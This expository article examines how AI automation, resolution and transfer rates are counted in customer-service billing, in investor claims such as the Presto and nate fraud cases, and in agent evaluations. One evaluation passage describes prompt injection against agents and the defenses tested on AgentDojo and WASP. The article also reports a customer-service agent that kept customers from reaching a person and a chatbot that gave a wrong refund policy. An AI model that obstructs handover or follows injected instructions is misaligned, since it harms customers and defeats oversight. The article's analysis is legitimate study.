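A customer can ask for a person and still generate a charge if the buyer has set Fin to collect information before a transfer and the customer doesn't supply it, according to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*.

The invented shop would pay $73.26 for 74 resolutions, or $1.22 for each problem solved. The vendor would earn $13.86 of that from the 14 chats that solved nothing. The shop would overpay, but its support manager could report a resolution rate of 74% instead of 60%, and no employee would have to help those 14 customers. Their problems would remain unsolved, and the shop would also lose if they took their business elsewhere.

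There is a reasonable case for charging when the customer goes silent, since many satisfied customers leave without saying so. If the shop paid only for confirmed resolutions, it would get 36 of its 60 solved problems free, and the vendor would have to charge $2.82 per confirmed resolution to earn the same amount. Buyers can also exploit strict terms. If any reply from an employee cancelled the charge, a shop could send every customer a follow-up message and pay nothing.

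Intercom briefly told customers that it no longer charged for a chat if an employee replied after Fin. In May 2025 a buyer praised the change in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025). A company representative answered that the announcement had been a mistake and that such chats still counted as resolutions if the customer hadn't asked for more help.

bosbeest had also checked the resolutions. Of 40 tickets that involved Fin, the software marked 16 as resolved, and bosbeest judged that Fin hadn't solved nine of them. That leaves seven, for a true rate of 17.5% instead of 40% (the post gives 12.5%, apparently by mistake). This is one unhappy buyer's judgement of very few tickets, and the share of false resolutions could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three quarters. But any buyer could do the same check in an afternoon.

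Intercom also charges for some of Fin's transfers. If a buyer sets up a procedure in which the agent collects an order number and photos of a broken lamp and then passes the case to the refunds team, the transfer costs $0.99. Intercom said it charges for outcomes instead of resolutions partly because this lets buyers include a human where compliance rules require one. Charging for transfers is sensible, because a vendor that earns nothing from them has a reason to make its agent avoid them. Oddly, though, the same transfer is free under the Fin terms if the buyer writes the instruction in the general escalation rules instead of in the procedure.

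### Terms that tighten the count

A contract can cancel the charge when a customer reopens the case. Fin does this if the customer returns to the same conversation, even in a later billing period. SparrowDesk cancels its $0.70 charge if the customer replies within 24 hours or a human joins, but treats a later message as a new conversation.

A customer may also start a new chat about the old problem. Fin reports how many customers do so within 24, 48 or 72 hours, but its billing terms provide a deduction only if the customer returns to the same conversation. Even 72 hours is too short for many problems. A customer told that a refund will take five working days has no reason to complain before the sixth, so the contract's period for counting returns should be longer than the longest wait the agent promises.

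*Why Salesforce Agentforce Contact Center Just Changed the Automation Scorecard* (Carter, 2026) reports that Salesforce, a business software company, charges $2 per resolution for an agent, and nothing if the customer asks for a human or leaves negative feedback. Under these terms, Salesforce wouldn't charge for the four customers who complained before leaving the invented shop, but it might charge for the nine who left silently. Carter advises buyers to ask who decides that an issue is resolved, and to request the number of reopened cases and repeat contacts for each type of problem. An average can hide a failure to handle billing disputes if the agent also resolves thousands of password resets.

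An automatic check can catch some silent failures. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* describes a rule that requires both 72 hours of inactivity and an AI evaluation confirming that the agent's response was relevant. This check can still miss answers that are relevant but wrong.

None of these terms reliably catches the five customers who believed a wrong answer. To find such cases, someone who knows the shop's policies has to read a random sample of the "resolved" chats. In the invented shop, 14 of 74 resolutions (19%) are false, and a random sample of 200 resolved chats from a longer period would estimate that share to within about five percentage points.

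### A wrong answer that looked resolved

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its actual policy did not allow applications after travel. That policy was on another page of the same site.

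In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages. It rejected the suggestion that the airline's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

The chat was contained by the usual definitions. It would probably also have counted as resolved under terms like Fin's, because a customer who believes the answer has nothing more to ask. Moffatt learned that the answer was wrong only after he applied for a refund, and that application wouldn't have reopened the chat. At $0.99 per resolution, the damages for this one answer would pay for several hundred chats.

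### Klarna's 700 agents

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made the best-known claim for a customer-service agent. Heise online's *After AI offensive* recounts that in February 2024 Klarna announced its assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time employees, and that customers were as satisfied with it as with human staff. Shares in the world's largest call-centre operator slumped. The assistant had handled about 2.3 million conversations. Gizmodo puts its share of conversations in the first month at two-thirds, while Tech.co's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* puts it at 75%.

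Both numbers measure how much work went to the assistant, not how well it did. The 700 figure is also hard to interpret. At 160 hours a month each, 700 employees would have less than three minutes per conversation, so perhaps most questions were easy, or perhaps Klarna credited the assistant with only some of them. Satisfaction scores come only from customers who answer the survey, and the easy questions probably went to the assistant.

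Outsource Accelerator reports a 25% reduction in repeat issues, which was Klarna's best evidence that its assistant was resolving customers' problems. If the assistant had been giving most people useless answers, many of them would have come back. But some customers give up instead, which also lowers the repeat rate.

In February 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that AI could already do every job humans do. Three months later, according to Fortune (2025), he told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality". PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Klarna began recruiting people to work remotely "in an Uber-type of setup" and that Siemiatkowski promised customers would always be able to reach a human.

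Klarna kept using the assistant, though much of the coverage treated this as the assistant's failure. It was still handling about two-thirds of inquiries, and a spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "very much still AI-first". By early 2026 Klarna was claiming that the assistant did the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, a secondary source. That number had risen by about a fifth over a period in which the chief executive admitted that quality had suffered. Nothing here suggests that Klarna's figures were false, as some automation claims made to investors have been, but nobody could have detected the drop in quality from them.

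### Salesforce raises its transfer rate

Salesforce put its Agentforce agent on its help site in October 2024. Bernard Slowey, the executive in charge, told VentureBeat that the agent transferred only 1% of conversations at first, and that the team celebrated. The team then read the conversations and found that customers wanted a person, but "The agent kept trying. It was just getting in the way." Salesforce made it easier to reach an engineer, the transfer rate rose to about 5%, and customer satisfaction went up, according to its chief digital officer.

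Salesforce has since defended the higher rate. In its *Lessons from 500,000 Agentforce Customer Conversations*, from spring 2025, Slowey calls a rate of 4% "purposeful" and says the company doesn't aim to lower it. Its *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team* explains that the agent also transfers customers who swear or otherwise show frustration, even if they haven't asked for a human.

*Salesforce Crosses 1 Million Agentforce Conversations* contradicts this account, quoting Slowey as saying that the transfer rate was 26% at launch and that Salesforce had cut it to 5%. One of the interviewers may have misunderstood him, since Tectonic's *The Agentic AI Revolution in Customer Service* gives 26% as the early rate of abandoned chats. VentureBeat's version is easier to believe, because an executive has little reason to invent a story in which his team celebrates a bad result.

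An agent with a low transfer rate can still leave many customers without a resolution. In spring 2025 Salesforce put its agent's resolution rate at 84%. With 4% of conversations transferred to an engineer, the remaining 12%, or about 60,000 of the first 500,000, ended with neither a resolution nor a transfer.

Many of the resolved chats probably didn't replace an employee's work either. The agent took nine months to handle a million conversations, and support cases fell by 5% in that time. Salesforce says it gets around two million support requests a year, so a 5% fall over nine months is roughly 80,000 requests. If the agent resolved 840,000 conversations, only about one in ten replaced a request to staff. The true share may be higher if demand was growing, but most of these customers would probably have otherwise searched the help pages themselves. Saving them the search is useful, but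 much less so than doing 84% of the support team's work.

The reported resolution rate has since dropped. In mid-2026 Salesforce said its agent had resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries, but by September its help site gave the rate as "more than 63%" of over five million conversations. If both are running totals, the agent had resolved about 3 million by the first date and 3.15 million by the second, so it resolved only about 20% of the conversations in between. Such a sudden drop is unlikely, and a change in the definition or the period measured would better explain the numbers. The help site gives no reason for the lower figure.

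Salesforce's data on its customers' agents show how much resolution and transfer rates depend on the denominator. The agents solved seven in ten chats without a person and transferred 32% to one. Fitkin, in *How We Decide When an Agent Hands Off to a Human*, points out that these shares add up to more than 100% because they have different denominators. He also warns that the data cover only businesses that kept their agents running every month, so failed projects are missing. Salesforce (2026) completed its purchase of Fin on 10 September 2026 and gives Fin's average resolution rate as 76%. The company now sells two agents with different rules for how to count a customer's silence.

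### A right to reach a person

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported in *Chatbots in Consumer Finance* (2023) that bank customers had got stuck in loops of unhelpful replies with no way to reach a person, the same experience that Slowey's team found in its transcripts. In a December 2023 survey of 5,728 customers by the research firm Gartner, 64% said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. Their most common worry was that it would become harder to reach a human.

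Some lawmakers have passed or proposed a right to reach a human. A European Union directive on financial services sold at a distance, which applies from June 2026, lets consumers dealing with a chatbot or similar tool request human intervention before they sign a contract, and in justified cases afterwards. Spain's customer-service law of December 2025 goes further, requiring large companies and suppliers of basic services to offer a person on request and setting a target of answering 95% of such requests within three minutes. In the United States, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would require companies to disclose the use of AI and, if a customer asks, to transfer them to a human in the United States.

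When customers have a right to speak to a person, the transfer rate mainly measures how often they choose to leave the AI agent, whether because it failed or because they never wanted to talk to it. Without that right, the rate also depends on how often the company lets them transfer, and Salesforce's 1% mostly reflected this.

In the invented shop, suppose that a new law lets 12 of the 15 frustrated customers reach an employee, and that ten of the 60 whom the agent would have helped also ask for one straight away:

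| | Before the right | After the right |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by the agent | 60 | 50 |
| Transferred | 20 | 42 |
| Abandoned | 15 | 3 |
| Wrong answer, unnoticed | 5 | 5 |
| Containment rate | 80% | 58% |

The agent looks much worse, although it hasn't changed and the number of customers left without help has fallen from 20 to 8. The ten customers who asked for a person straight away are like a nervous test driver who takes over as a precaution. To judge the agent, the shop should count them separately from those who asked after a failed answer.

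A transfer helps a customer only if a person answers. If customers have a right to a human but no limit on the wait, a company can comply by putting them in a 40-minute queue, where many will hang up. The company would then record a transfer instead of an abandoned chat, so the transfer rate needs to be reported with the waiting time and the share of transferred customers who reached a person.

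## Automation rates told to investors: Presto and nate

Companies that raise money often tell investors how much of their work an AI system does without people. Investors want to know because this affects how costs grow. Suppose a system takes a million restaurant orders a year, and each order that needs a person takes 90 seconds of that person's time. The company pays for 1,250 hours of work a year if 5% of orders need a person, and 25,000 hours if all of them do.

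The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that regulates the sale of shares, has brought two cases over automation rates told to investors. Presto Automation, which sold an ordering system to restaurants, settled its case in January 2025. The other case is against Albert Saniger, who founded the shopping app nate. He also faces criminal charges, to which he has pleaded not guilty.

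### Presto's order takers

Presto Voice took customers' spoken orders at drive-through restaurants. In five filings for share offerings between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed that the product "eliminat[es] human order taking". *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the SEC order that settled the case, found that it did not. Presto accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

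In the first version that ran on Presto's own technology, software turned the customer's speech into text. A worker at another site, usually in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order, and the software then spoke the confirmation. The system needed a worker for every order. A newer version, which Presto began testing at a few restaurants in June 2023, could complete some orders alone, but workers still entered about 70% of all orders.

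Before September 2022, every Presto unit in service ran on technology from another company, Hi Auto. Presto called it "our technology" in its filings. Its executives understood that Hi Auto also used human agents, but they didn't know in detail to what extent.

### Who counted as a human

Presto gave investors an "automated order completion" rate and a "non-intervention" rate, and used the terms interchangeably. It reported an automated order completion rate of 95% to 99% at its largest customer's restaurants, and said that its non-intervention rate had consistently been above 95%. Both rates counted orders completed without help from *restaurant staff*, so an order typed in entirely by a worker in Manila still counted as completed without intervention.

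In December 2023, Presto disclosed how the figures for its own technology fitted together:

| Measure | Share of orders |
|---|---|
| Completed without restaurant staff, average of all restaurants | 85% |
| Needed an off-site worker, original version | 100% |
| Needed an off-site worker, version on trial | About 70% |

Most restaurants still had the original version. At a typical one, 85 of 100 orders might have needed no help from anyone in the building, but all 100 involved a person, either on site or elsewhere.

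A restaurant manager can use the 85% figure to see how often the crew has to stop making food and take an order, but an investor can't use it to work out how many people Presto has to pay.

The non-intervention rate is also a poor measure of whether the software is improving. Verdict Foodservice describes a later version, called Pure AI, that has no off-site workers and passes an order to restaurant staff when it can't process it. Suppose the software can complete 30 of every 100 orders alone. If off-site workers enter the other 70 and restaurant staff help with 15 of those, the non-intervention rate is 85%. If Presto removes the off-site workers, restaurant staff have to take all 70, and the rate falls to 30% even though the software is as good as before.

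In October 2022 a Presto executive told colleagues not to use "automation rate" with customers "because it infers no supervision which isn't true". In January 2023 another executive objected that Presto was advertising 95% accuracy to investors when "AI is doing NONE of the work and all orders are processed by humans". The SEC found that several other senior executives had raised similar concerns, but that Presto corrected its statements only after learning of the investigation. Nobody at the company was formally responsible for checking that its filings were accurate.

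It's unclear whether Presto "consistently" reached 95% even under its own definition. When it disclosed the 85% average, it added that only certain restaurants reached 95% or more, and the SEC didn't establish what the average had been in January 2023. The figures for Presto's largest customer came from Hi Auto, and Presto hadn't verified them.

Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus* quotes a stronger claim from August 2023, that Presto Voice took over 95% of orders "without any human intervention". That wording covers intervention by anyone, not only restaurant staff. The SEC's findings end in May 2023, so they don't cover this claim.

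### What Saniger told nate's investors

nate offered to buy things for people. A user who saw a pair of shoes in an online shop tapped "buy", and the app was supposed to choose the size, fill in the address and payment details, and complete the purchase. In the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), the agency alleges that Saniger told investors AI did this, while contract workers did it by hand. He raised over $42 million between 2019 and 2021, and also sold $3 million of his own shares.

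One investor asked about nate's "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". Saniger replied in February 2020 that success ranged from 93% to 97%, and was above 99% for the shops and customers nate was targeting. According to the SEC, people were completing virtually all orders by hand at the time. In June 2021, as a second, larger funding round was closing, an employee confirmed to Saniger in a message that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

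Saniger qualified his reply, writing that he was looking at "the automation piece only", leaving out things like failed credit cards, and assuming a user base that represented the whole world. His lawyers may argue that he was describing how well the technology could perform, not how nate was processing orders that week. But the investor had asked about "today" and about human involvement, so the SEC has a strong argument that the answer was misleading in context.

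*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the federal prosecutors' summary of the indictment, says hundreds of contractors worked in a call centre in the Philippines as "purchasing assistants". The prosecutors put the automation rate at "effectively zero percent". They allege that Saniger told employees to keep the rate secret, restricted access to the dashboard that displayed it, and gave false reasons for the secrecy, such as claiming the data was a trade secret. The SEC adds that he told the engineers working on automation not to report their progress to other staff.

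This secrecy may have made it harder for outsiders to learn the truth from employees. At Presto, by contrast, the reliance on people was common knowledge among executives, but investors didn't hear about it for more than a year.

Test purchases didn't reveal the workers either. An investor's employee bought something through the app and believed afterward that it worked as described, but the purchase didn't show whether a person or software had placed the order. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them potential investors' email addresses so that staff could complete those investors' later orders quickly. An investor might have learned more by ordering from an email address the company didn't know and timing the order, since Saniger had told another fund that orders took ten seconds on average.

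From autumn 2021, nate completed a significant share of purchases without manual work by using bots, which are scripts written for particular websites. An honest automation rate would then have been well above zero, but it still wouldn't have supported the claim that the app could buy anything anywhere, because success on the sites the bots were written for is weak evidence of readiness on others. Saniger himself had warned early investors in his pitch that bots crash whenever a shop adds a product or changes its design.

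nate failed to raise more money after a news article questioned its use of AI in June 2022, and it closed in January 2023. Its investors lost nearly everything they had put in.

All of this remains an allegation. Prosecutors charged Saniger with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reported that he pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and was released on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain. *The First Real Test* (2026), a client alert dated 11 June from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, described the criminal and SEC cases as in their early stages. The criminal court had set a deadline of September 2026 for pretrial motions and a status conference for 5 November. The SEC's case had moved more slowly because the agency had to serve Saniger with the papers in Spain.

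### A false number, a hidden definition and silence

An automation claim can mislead investors in several ways, and the law doesn't treat them alike. Take an invented vendor whose off-site workers enter all of its orders, while restaurant staff have to help with 5%:

| Wrong | What the vendor tells investors | Does anti-fraud law reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| False number | "Our AI completes 95% of orders alone" | Yes, if it matters to investors and the vendor was at fault |
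| True number, undisclosed definition | "Our non-intervention rate is 95%" | Probably, on the SEC's reasoning about Presto |
| Silence about human labour | "We process drive-through orders" | Usually not, unless it makes another statement misleading |

Saniger is accused mainly of giving a false number. Presto's claim to have eliminated human order taking was false in the same way, although it contained no figure. Assuming Presto counted correctly, its non-intervention rate is the best example of a company not disclosing how it defined a rate.

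Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act prohibits obtaining money in a sale of securities through an untrue statement of a material fact. It also prohibits omitting a material fact if that makes the company's statements misleading. A fact is *material*, roughly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important. For Presto, the SEC pointed to an analyst who took "non-intervention" to mean that no human of any kind was involved. The analyst would have considered the real meaning important when rating the shares.

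Negligence is enough to break this rule, so the SEC didn't need to prove that anyone at Presto meant to deceive investors, although the executives' messages would have helped it do so. The SEC has also accused Saniger of violating section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act and SEC Rule 10b-5, alleging that he acted knowingly or recklessly.

Omissions are the hardest to penalize, because the law requires that an omission make something the company said misleading. Presto's failure to mention Hi Auto was misleading because Presto had described the technology as its own. If it had said nothing about whose technology it used or how much was automated, the SEC would have had a much weaker case. Similarly, the robotaxi companies that refused to tell Senator Markey how often their vehicles received remote assistance didn't make a misleading statement to investors merely by refusing.

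It's also unclear when a company is liable for reporting an automation rate without disclosing how it defines one. Presto settled without a trial, and the settlement's findings don't bind anyone else. Quinn Emanuel says the earlier settlements have left the limits of liability for AI claims poorly defined, and calls Saniger's the first such case heading for trial. But a conviction there would mostly confirm that a founder can't claim 93% when the true rate is near zero. It might do little to clarify whether a company is liable if it counted honestly but didn't disclose its definition.

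### Why the law protects investors

These rules protect people who buy securities. They give no claim to a nate customer whose payment details a stranger typed into a website, or to a drive-through customer who got the wrong burger. People harmed by a system's mistakes have to rely on other areas of law. Jake Moffatt, for example, recovered his money from Air Canada for negligent misrepresentation.

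The test of materiality has the same limit. Suppose a company with $100 billion in revenue runs a small trial of delivery robots, and staff have to stop a robot from hitting someone once a day. Pedestrians would want to know that, but shareholders might reasonably consider the trial too small to affect the share price. In that case, a misleading figure about the trial might not break these rules.

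Disclosures to investors sometimes benefit other people too. Presto was a listed company, so its corrections went into public filings, where journalists found the 70% figure. nate was privately held and pitched to a small number of funds, so even a truthful pitch could have left its users uninformed.

### What anti-fraud law can't supply

Neither case depended on a special rule for AI. Quinn Emanuel compares them with the SEC's 2018 case against Theranos, which claimed that its own analyser could run a wide range of blood tests but ran most samples on modified commercial machines. A company that publishes an automation rate already has good legal reasons to check the count and explain whom it leaves out. Shareholders can also sue, and they filed 16 AI-related class actions in 2025, up from seven in 2023.

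The penalties can be slight, though. Perera (2025), in *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product*, describes Presto's settlement as non-monetary. The SEC said it had considered the company's financial condition, cooperation and corrections. By then Nasdaq had delisted Presto's shares and the company had sold its assets. Mira (2025), in *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix*, reports that the business continued under a new name with its team, customers and $18 million in new funding.

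General anti-fraud law also doesn't provide a common definition. Presto could have corrected its non-intervention rate by adding "by restaurant staff". A competitor could count an intervention whenever any human touches an order, and a third company could leave out workers who only confirm what the software heard. If each explained its rule, none would mislead anyone, but investors still couldn't use the rates to rank the three companies. Buyers have the same problem with customer-service vendors' resolution rates, even when the vendors publish their rules.

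The law also doesn't generally require a company to publish an automation rate. After the Presto case, a cautious lawyer might advise a client to define its rate clearly, or to drop the figure and talk about "AI-assisted ordering". Dropping the figure is cheaper and probably safer for the company, but it leaves everyone else with less information.

Enforcement also comes late. Presto made its first misleading statement in November 2021, explained its reliance on people about two years later, and settled more than three years after that first statement. The government charged Saniger over five years after he gave the 93% figure and two years after nate closed. The delay cost investors in the shopping app their money. If the hidden workers had been preventing injuries, people could have been hurt before anyone outside the company knew how much the system depended on those workers.

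## Tests that fix the amount of human help in advance

Presto chose which people counted as human help. Researchers have proposed tests in which an evaluator sets the rules for help beforehand and then measures how many tasks the agent completes. A nervous driver, a tired reviewer or a company that wants a low intervention rate can't change the result. Most of these tests don't involve a real supervisor, though, so the results depend on the evaluator's assumptions about one.

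### Adding help until the agent passes

Most benchmarks make an agent work alone and record how often it succeeds. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose an *assisted evaluation*, which looks for the least help the agent needs to reach a set accuracy, T. They name their five levels of autonomy after the user's role: operator (L1), collaborator (L2), consultant (L3), approver (L4) and observer (L5). The evaluation works like this:

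1. The agent attempts the tasks with no help. If it reaches T, it is an L5 agent.
2. If it falls short, a helper does what an approver would do, such as accepting or rejecting actions. The helper can be a person or another AI agent.
3. If that isn't enough, the helper also gives advice and preferences (L3), then shares the work (L2), and finally directs it (L1).
4. The helper logs all of this. Once the agent reaches T, the evaluator assigns the level that matches the help in the log.

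Suppose a hotel tests its email agent on 100 enquiries and sets T, the required success rate, at 90%. The agent handles 78 alone, 84 with approvals, and 92 with advice, so it is an L3 agent. If the hotel had set T at 80%, the same agent would be L4, and at 75% it would be L5. The level therefore means little unless the hotel also states T and the tasks.

Reaching L1 takes five rounds, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects and moving up or down from there. Repeating the same tasks could also distort the result, because a helper who has seen an enquiry twice gives better advice the third time. Using new tasks in each round would avoid this. Feng and colleagues only sketch the proposal and report no trial of it.

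### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose using such evaluations to support *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and surroundings. The developer would submit a working agent and an *autonomy case*, a structured argument with evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. An outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, would then test the agent privately and either issue the certificate or ask for changes.

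A developer who gave the agent a new tool, such as one that can alter a database, would have to renew the certificate, though a minor update might get a faster review. This rule addresses a problem with California's disengagement reports, which had no field for the software version.

The evaluation measures how much help an agent needs, while the certificate limits how independently it behaves. An agent that handles 78% of enquiries alone and never asks for anything needs L3 help but behaves like an L5 agent. Buyers should worry most about this combination, and would need both results to spot it.

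An L4 certificate also doesn't show that anyone reads the approval prompts. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among their open questions and offer no solution.

### Counting tasks completed with at most k requests

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this general kind in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. They study *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in data the agent reads, such as an email telling it to forward confidential files. Many agents guard against this by asking a person to approve every consequential action.

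Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures. *Human-in-the-loop load* is the total number of requests for human approval over all the tasks the agent completes. *TCR@k*, the task completion rate at k, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most k requests each. They call each request an intervention, but it is a handover, like Claude Code's approval prompts.

TCR@k shows how the requests are spread over the tasks, which an average hides. Here are two invented agents that each complete 100 tasks out of 100 and make 150 requests:

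| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with no requests | 70 | 10 |
| Tasks with 1 request | 0 | 40 |
| Tasks with 2 requests | 0 | 40 |
| Tasks with 3 requests | 0 | 10 |
| Tasks with 5 requests | 30 | 0 |
| Average requests per task | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| TCR@0 | 70% | 10% |
| TCR@3 | 70% | 100% |

A would be far more useful than B to a hotel with nobody on duty at night. During the day, when a receptionist can answer up to three questions per task, B would finish every task and A would leave 30 undone.

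### Four agents on AgentDojo

Kolluri and colleagues ran four agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks.

The Basic agent asks for approval before every consequential action. The second agent adds *information-flow control*, in which software labels data as trusted or untrusted and tracks who may read it. This agent asks for approval only when an action fails a security check, for example because it chose the action after reading an untrusted email.

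The third agent, Fides, also hides untrusted text from the planning model, which can still pass the text to a tool without reading it. The fourth, Prudentia, is the researchers' own design. It extends Fides by giving the planning model the security rules, so that the model can look for a plan that needs no approval.

These are the results with OpenAI's GPT-5, averaged over repeated runs:

| Agent | TCR@0 | TCR@1 | TCR@3 | Completed with no limit | Human-in-the-loop load |
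|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 35.1% | 63.2% | 70.7% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic with information-flow control | 43.4% | 66.2% | 70.7% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| Fides | 57.1% | 72.7% | 75.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 79.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia completed about twice as many tasks without a request as the Basic agent, and more tasks overall. Fides and the second agent resemble the invented pair. Their loads are almost equal, but the share of tasks completed without a request was 14 percentage points higher for Fides.

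The first two rows show that the approval rule alone can change TCR@0. Both agents completed 72.3% of the tasks, but the second had to ask about fewer of its actions. The change is reasonable here because the security check can establish that an injected instruction didn't influence an action. But the check can't catch an agent that misunderstands its user, and Kolluri and colleagues accept that it can replace human approval only for security.

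The load also leaves out failed tasks, so an agent can lower its load by failing, a flaw that TCR@k avoids. With the older GPT-4o, Fides had a load of 7.8 and the Basic agent had 59.4, but Fides completed only 56.3% of the tasks, compared with 72.2% for the Basic agent. Kolluri and colleagues leave out failures because the agent often kept repeating a blocked action, and a person would soon have stopped it. That is a fair reason not to count every repeat, but the person would still have spent time on the task.

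Prudentia isn't better with every model either. With GPT-4o it completed 42.5% of tasks without a request, fewer than Fides at 50.3%.

A second benchmark, WASP, tests agents on simulated GitLab and Reddit websites that contain injected instructions. Prudentia made no requests and no attack succeeded, while attacks diverted the Basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. But the load of zero is weak evidence about harder work, because the users' tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, and the agent can do both without reading any untrusted text.

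### A rule for sending cases to a clinician

*READY or Not* tests its search for the cheapest acceptable oversight policy on a retrospective audit of hospital records. One question is whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent must find the patient's normal creatinine level (a blood measure of kidney function), the time of the scan and the later blood results. It must also check for long-term dialysis, apply the clinical standard, and cite its evidence. It answers yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and states its confidence as a percentage.

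The policy here is a threshold on that confidence. If the agent's confidence reaches the threshold, the hospital accepts the answer. Otherwise a clinician reviews it. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those answers, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. No clinician took part in the study, which assumes that h is 90%.

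The researchers ran 16 AI systems on 750 cases. They used 375 cases to choose each system's threshold, aiming five percentage points above the target as a safety margin. They then froze the threshold and tested it on the other 375. A system passed only if the 95% lower bound on its reliability reached the target. With a target of 76%, five of the systems did as follows (accuracy alone comes from the first half of the cases):

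| System | Accuracy alone | Sent to a clinician | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | Failed |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | Passed |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Passed |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Passed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Passed by sending every case |

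A buyer who compared only the share of cases sent to a clinician would choose GLM-5.2, the only one of the 16 systems that failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass tells the buyer nothing about the system's own ability, because a clinician reviews every case and the 90% is the figure assumed for clinicians.

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more review. The correct answers are known, so we can estimate why. If both systems were as accurate on the second half of the cases as on the first, each gave about 100 wrong answers there. Sonnet 5's threshold sent 111 answers to review, of which about 60 were wrong and 51 right. GPT-5.4's threshold sent 147, of which about 52 were wrong and 95 right.

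In the earlier model, R = n × d + p, Sonnet 5's rule has a detection rate (d) of about 58%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.4's, and makes far fewer precautionary handovers (p). Both d and p can be calculated from the answer key, so no planted test is needed.

The size of this gap depends on the target, because a system that outputs only a few different confidence values has few thresholds to choose from. Gemini 3.1 Pro output five different values. *READY or Not* therefore recommends comparing systems over a range of targets. At a target of 80%, Sonnet 5 still sends fewer cases to review than GPT-5.4, 41.6% against 59.2%.

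### The price of reliability

The result of the procedure is a *deployment profile*. It states the policy, whether it passed, the reliability with its lower bound, the share of work that people do, the cost, and the assumptions behind all of these. A hospital can use it to decide how much reliability to buy. Suppose that running the agent costs $1 per case and a clinician's review costs $50. For 1,000 cases, Sonnet 5's results would then give:

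| Target | Cases reviewed | Estimated reliability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 120 | 81.7% | $7,000 |
| 76% | 296 | 85.6% | $15,800 |
| 80% | 416 | 88.1% | $21,800 |

Raising the target from the lowest to the highest triples the cost and yields 64 more correct answers, at about $230 each. Whether they are worth the money depends on the consequences of a wrong audit. The method allows a separate limit on severe losses, but the clinical study counts all wrong answers equally.

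Across 31 targets and all 16 systems, 95% of the frozen policies passed on the held-out cases. Without the five-point margin, only 46% would have passed, because a threshold that just reaches the target on the cases used to choose it often falls short on new ones. A company that uses the same data to choose its oversight rule and report its reliability will probably overstate that reliability.

### What to report beside an intervention rate

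The same problem arises with robots that stop or get help when a software detector flags uncertainty. Kim and colleagues separate the intervention rate from the success rate under intervention, and point out that the results are sensitive to the detector's threshold and calibration. They ask researchers to report both rates along with the detector's specification and calibration data.

A robot might ask for help whenever it estimates a risk of failure above 30%. Lowering that threshold to 10% could raise its requests from five to 20 per 100 tasks, even though its abilities haven't changed. If engineers set the threshold using pictures of tidy tables, the risk estimates may also be wrong on a cluttered table. A reader who has only the rate of requests can't tell which threshold was used or whether the risk estimates were accurate.

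A robot experiment shows why the success rate matters too. In *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026), a robot-control model called π0.5 could call on another AI model, Astra, during 200 test episodes. The helper wasn't human, but the counting problem is the same:

| Way of counting help | Figure |
|---|---|
| Episodes in which the robot consulted Astra | 30.5% |
| Episodes in which Astra acted | 6.5% |
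| Steps that Astra carried out | 12.4% |

The share of steps is higher than the share of episodes because Astra acted in only 13 episodes but took about 350 steps in each, nearly twice the length of an average episode.

None of the three figures measures how much the robot needed the help. It succeeded in 191 episodes (95.5%) alone and 195 with Astra available, a difference that could easily be chance. The 30.5% consultation rate therefore does not necessarily mean that the robot depended on Astra.

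The equipment also has to stay the same. *UniIntervene* (2026), which tests ways of training a robot arm, uses the same robot, camera positions and intervention interface for every method. If one method had an easier takeover button, people might intervene more often for that reason alone.

### Assumed helpers

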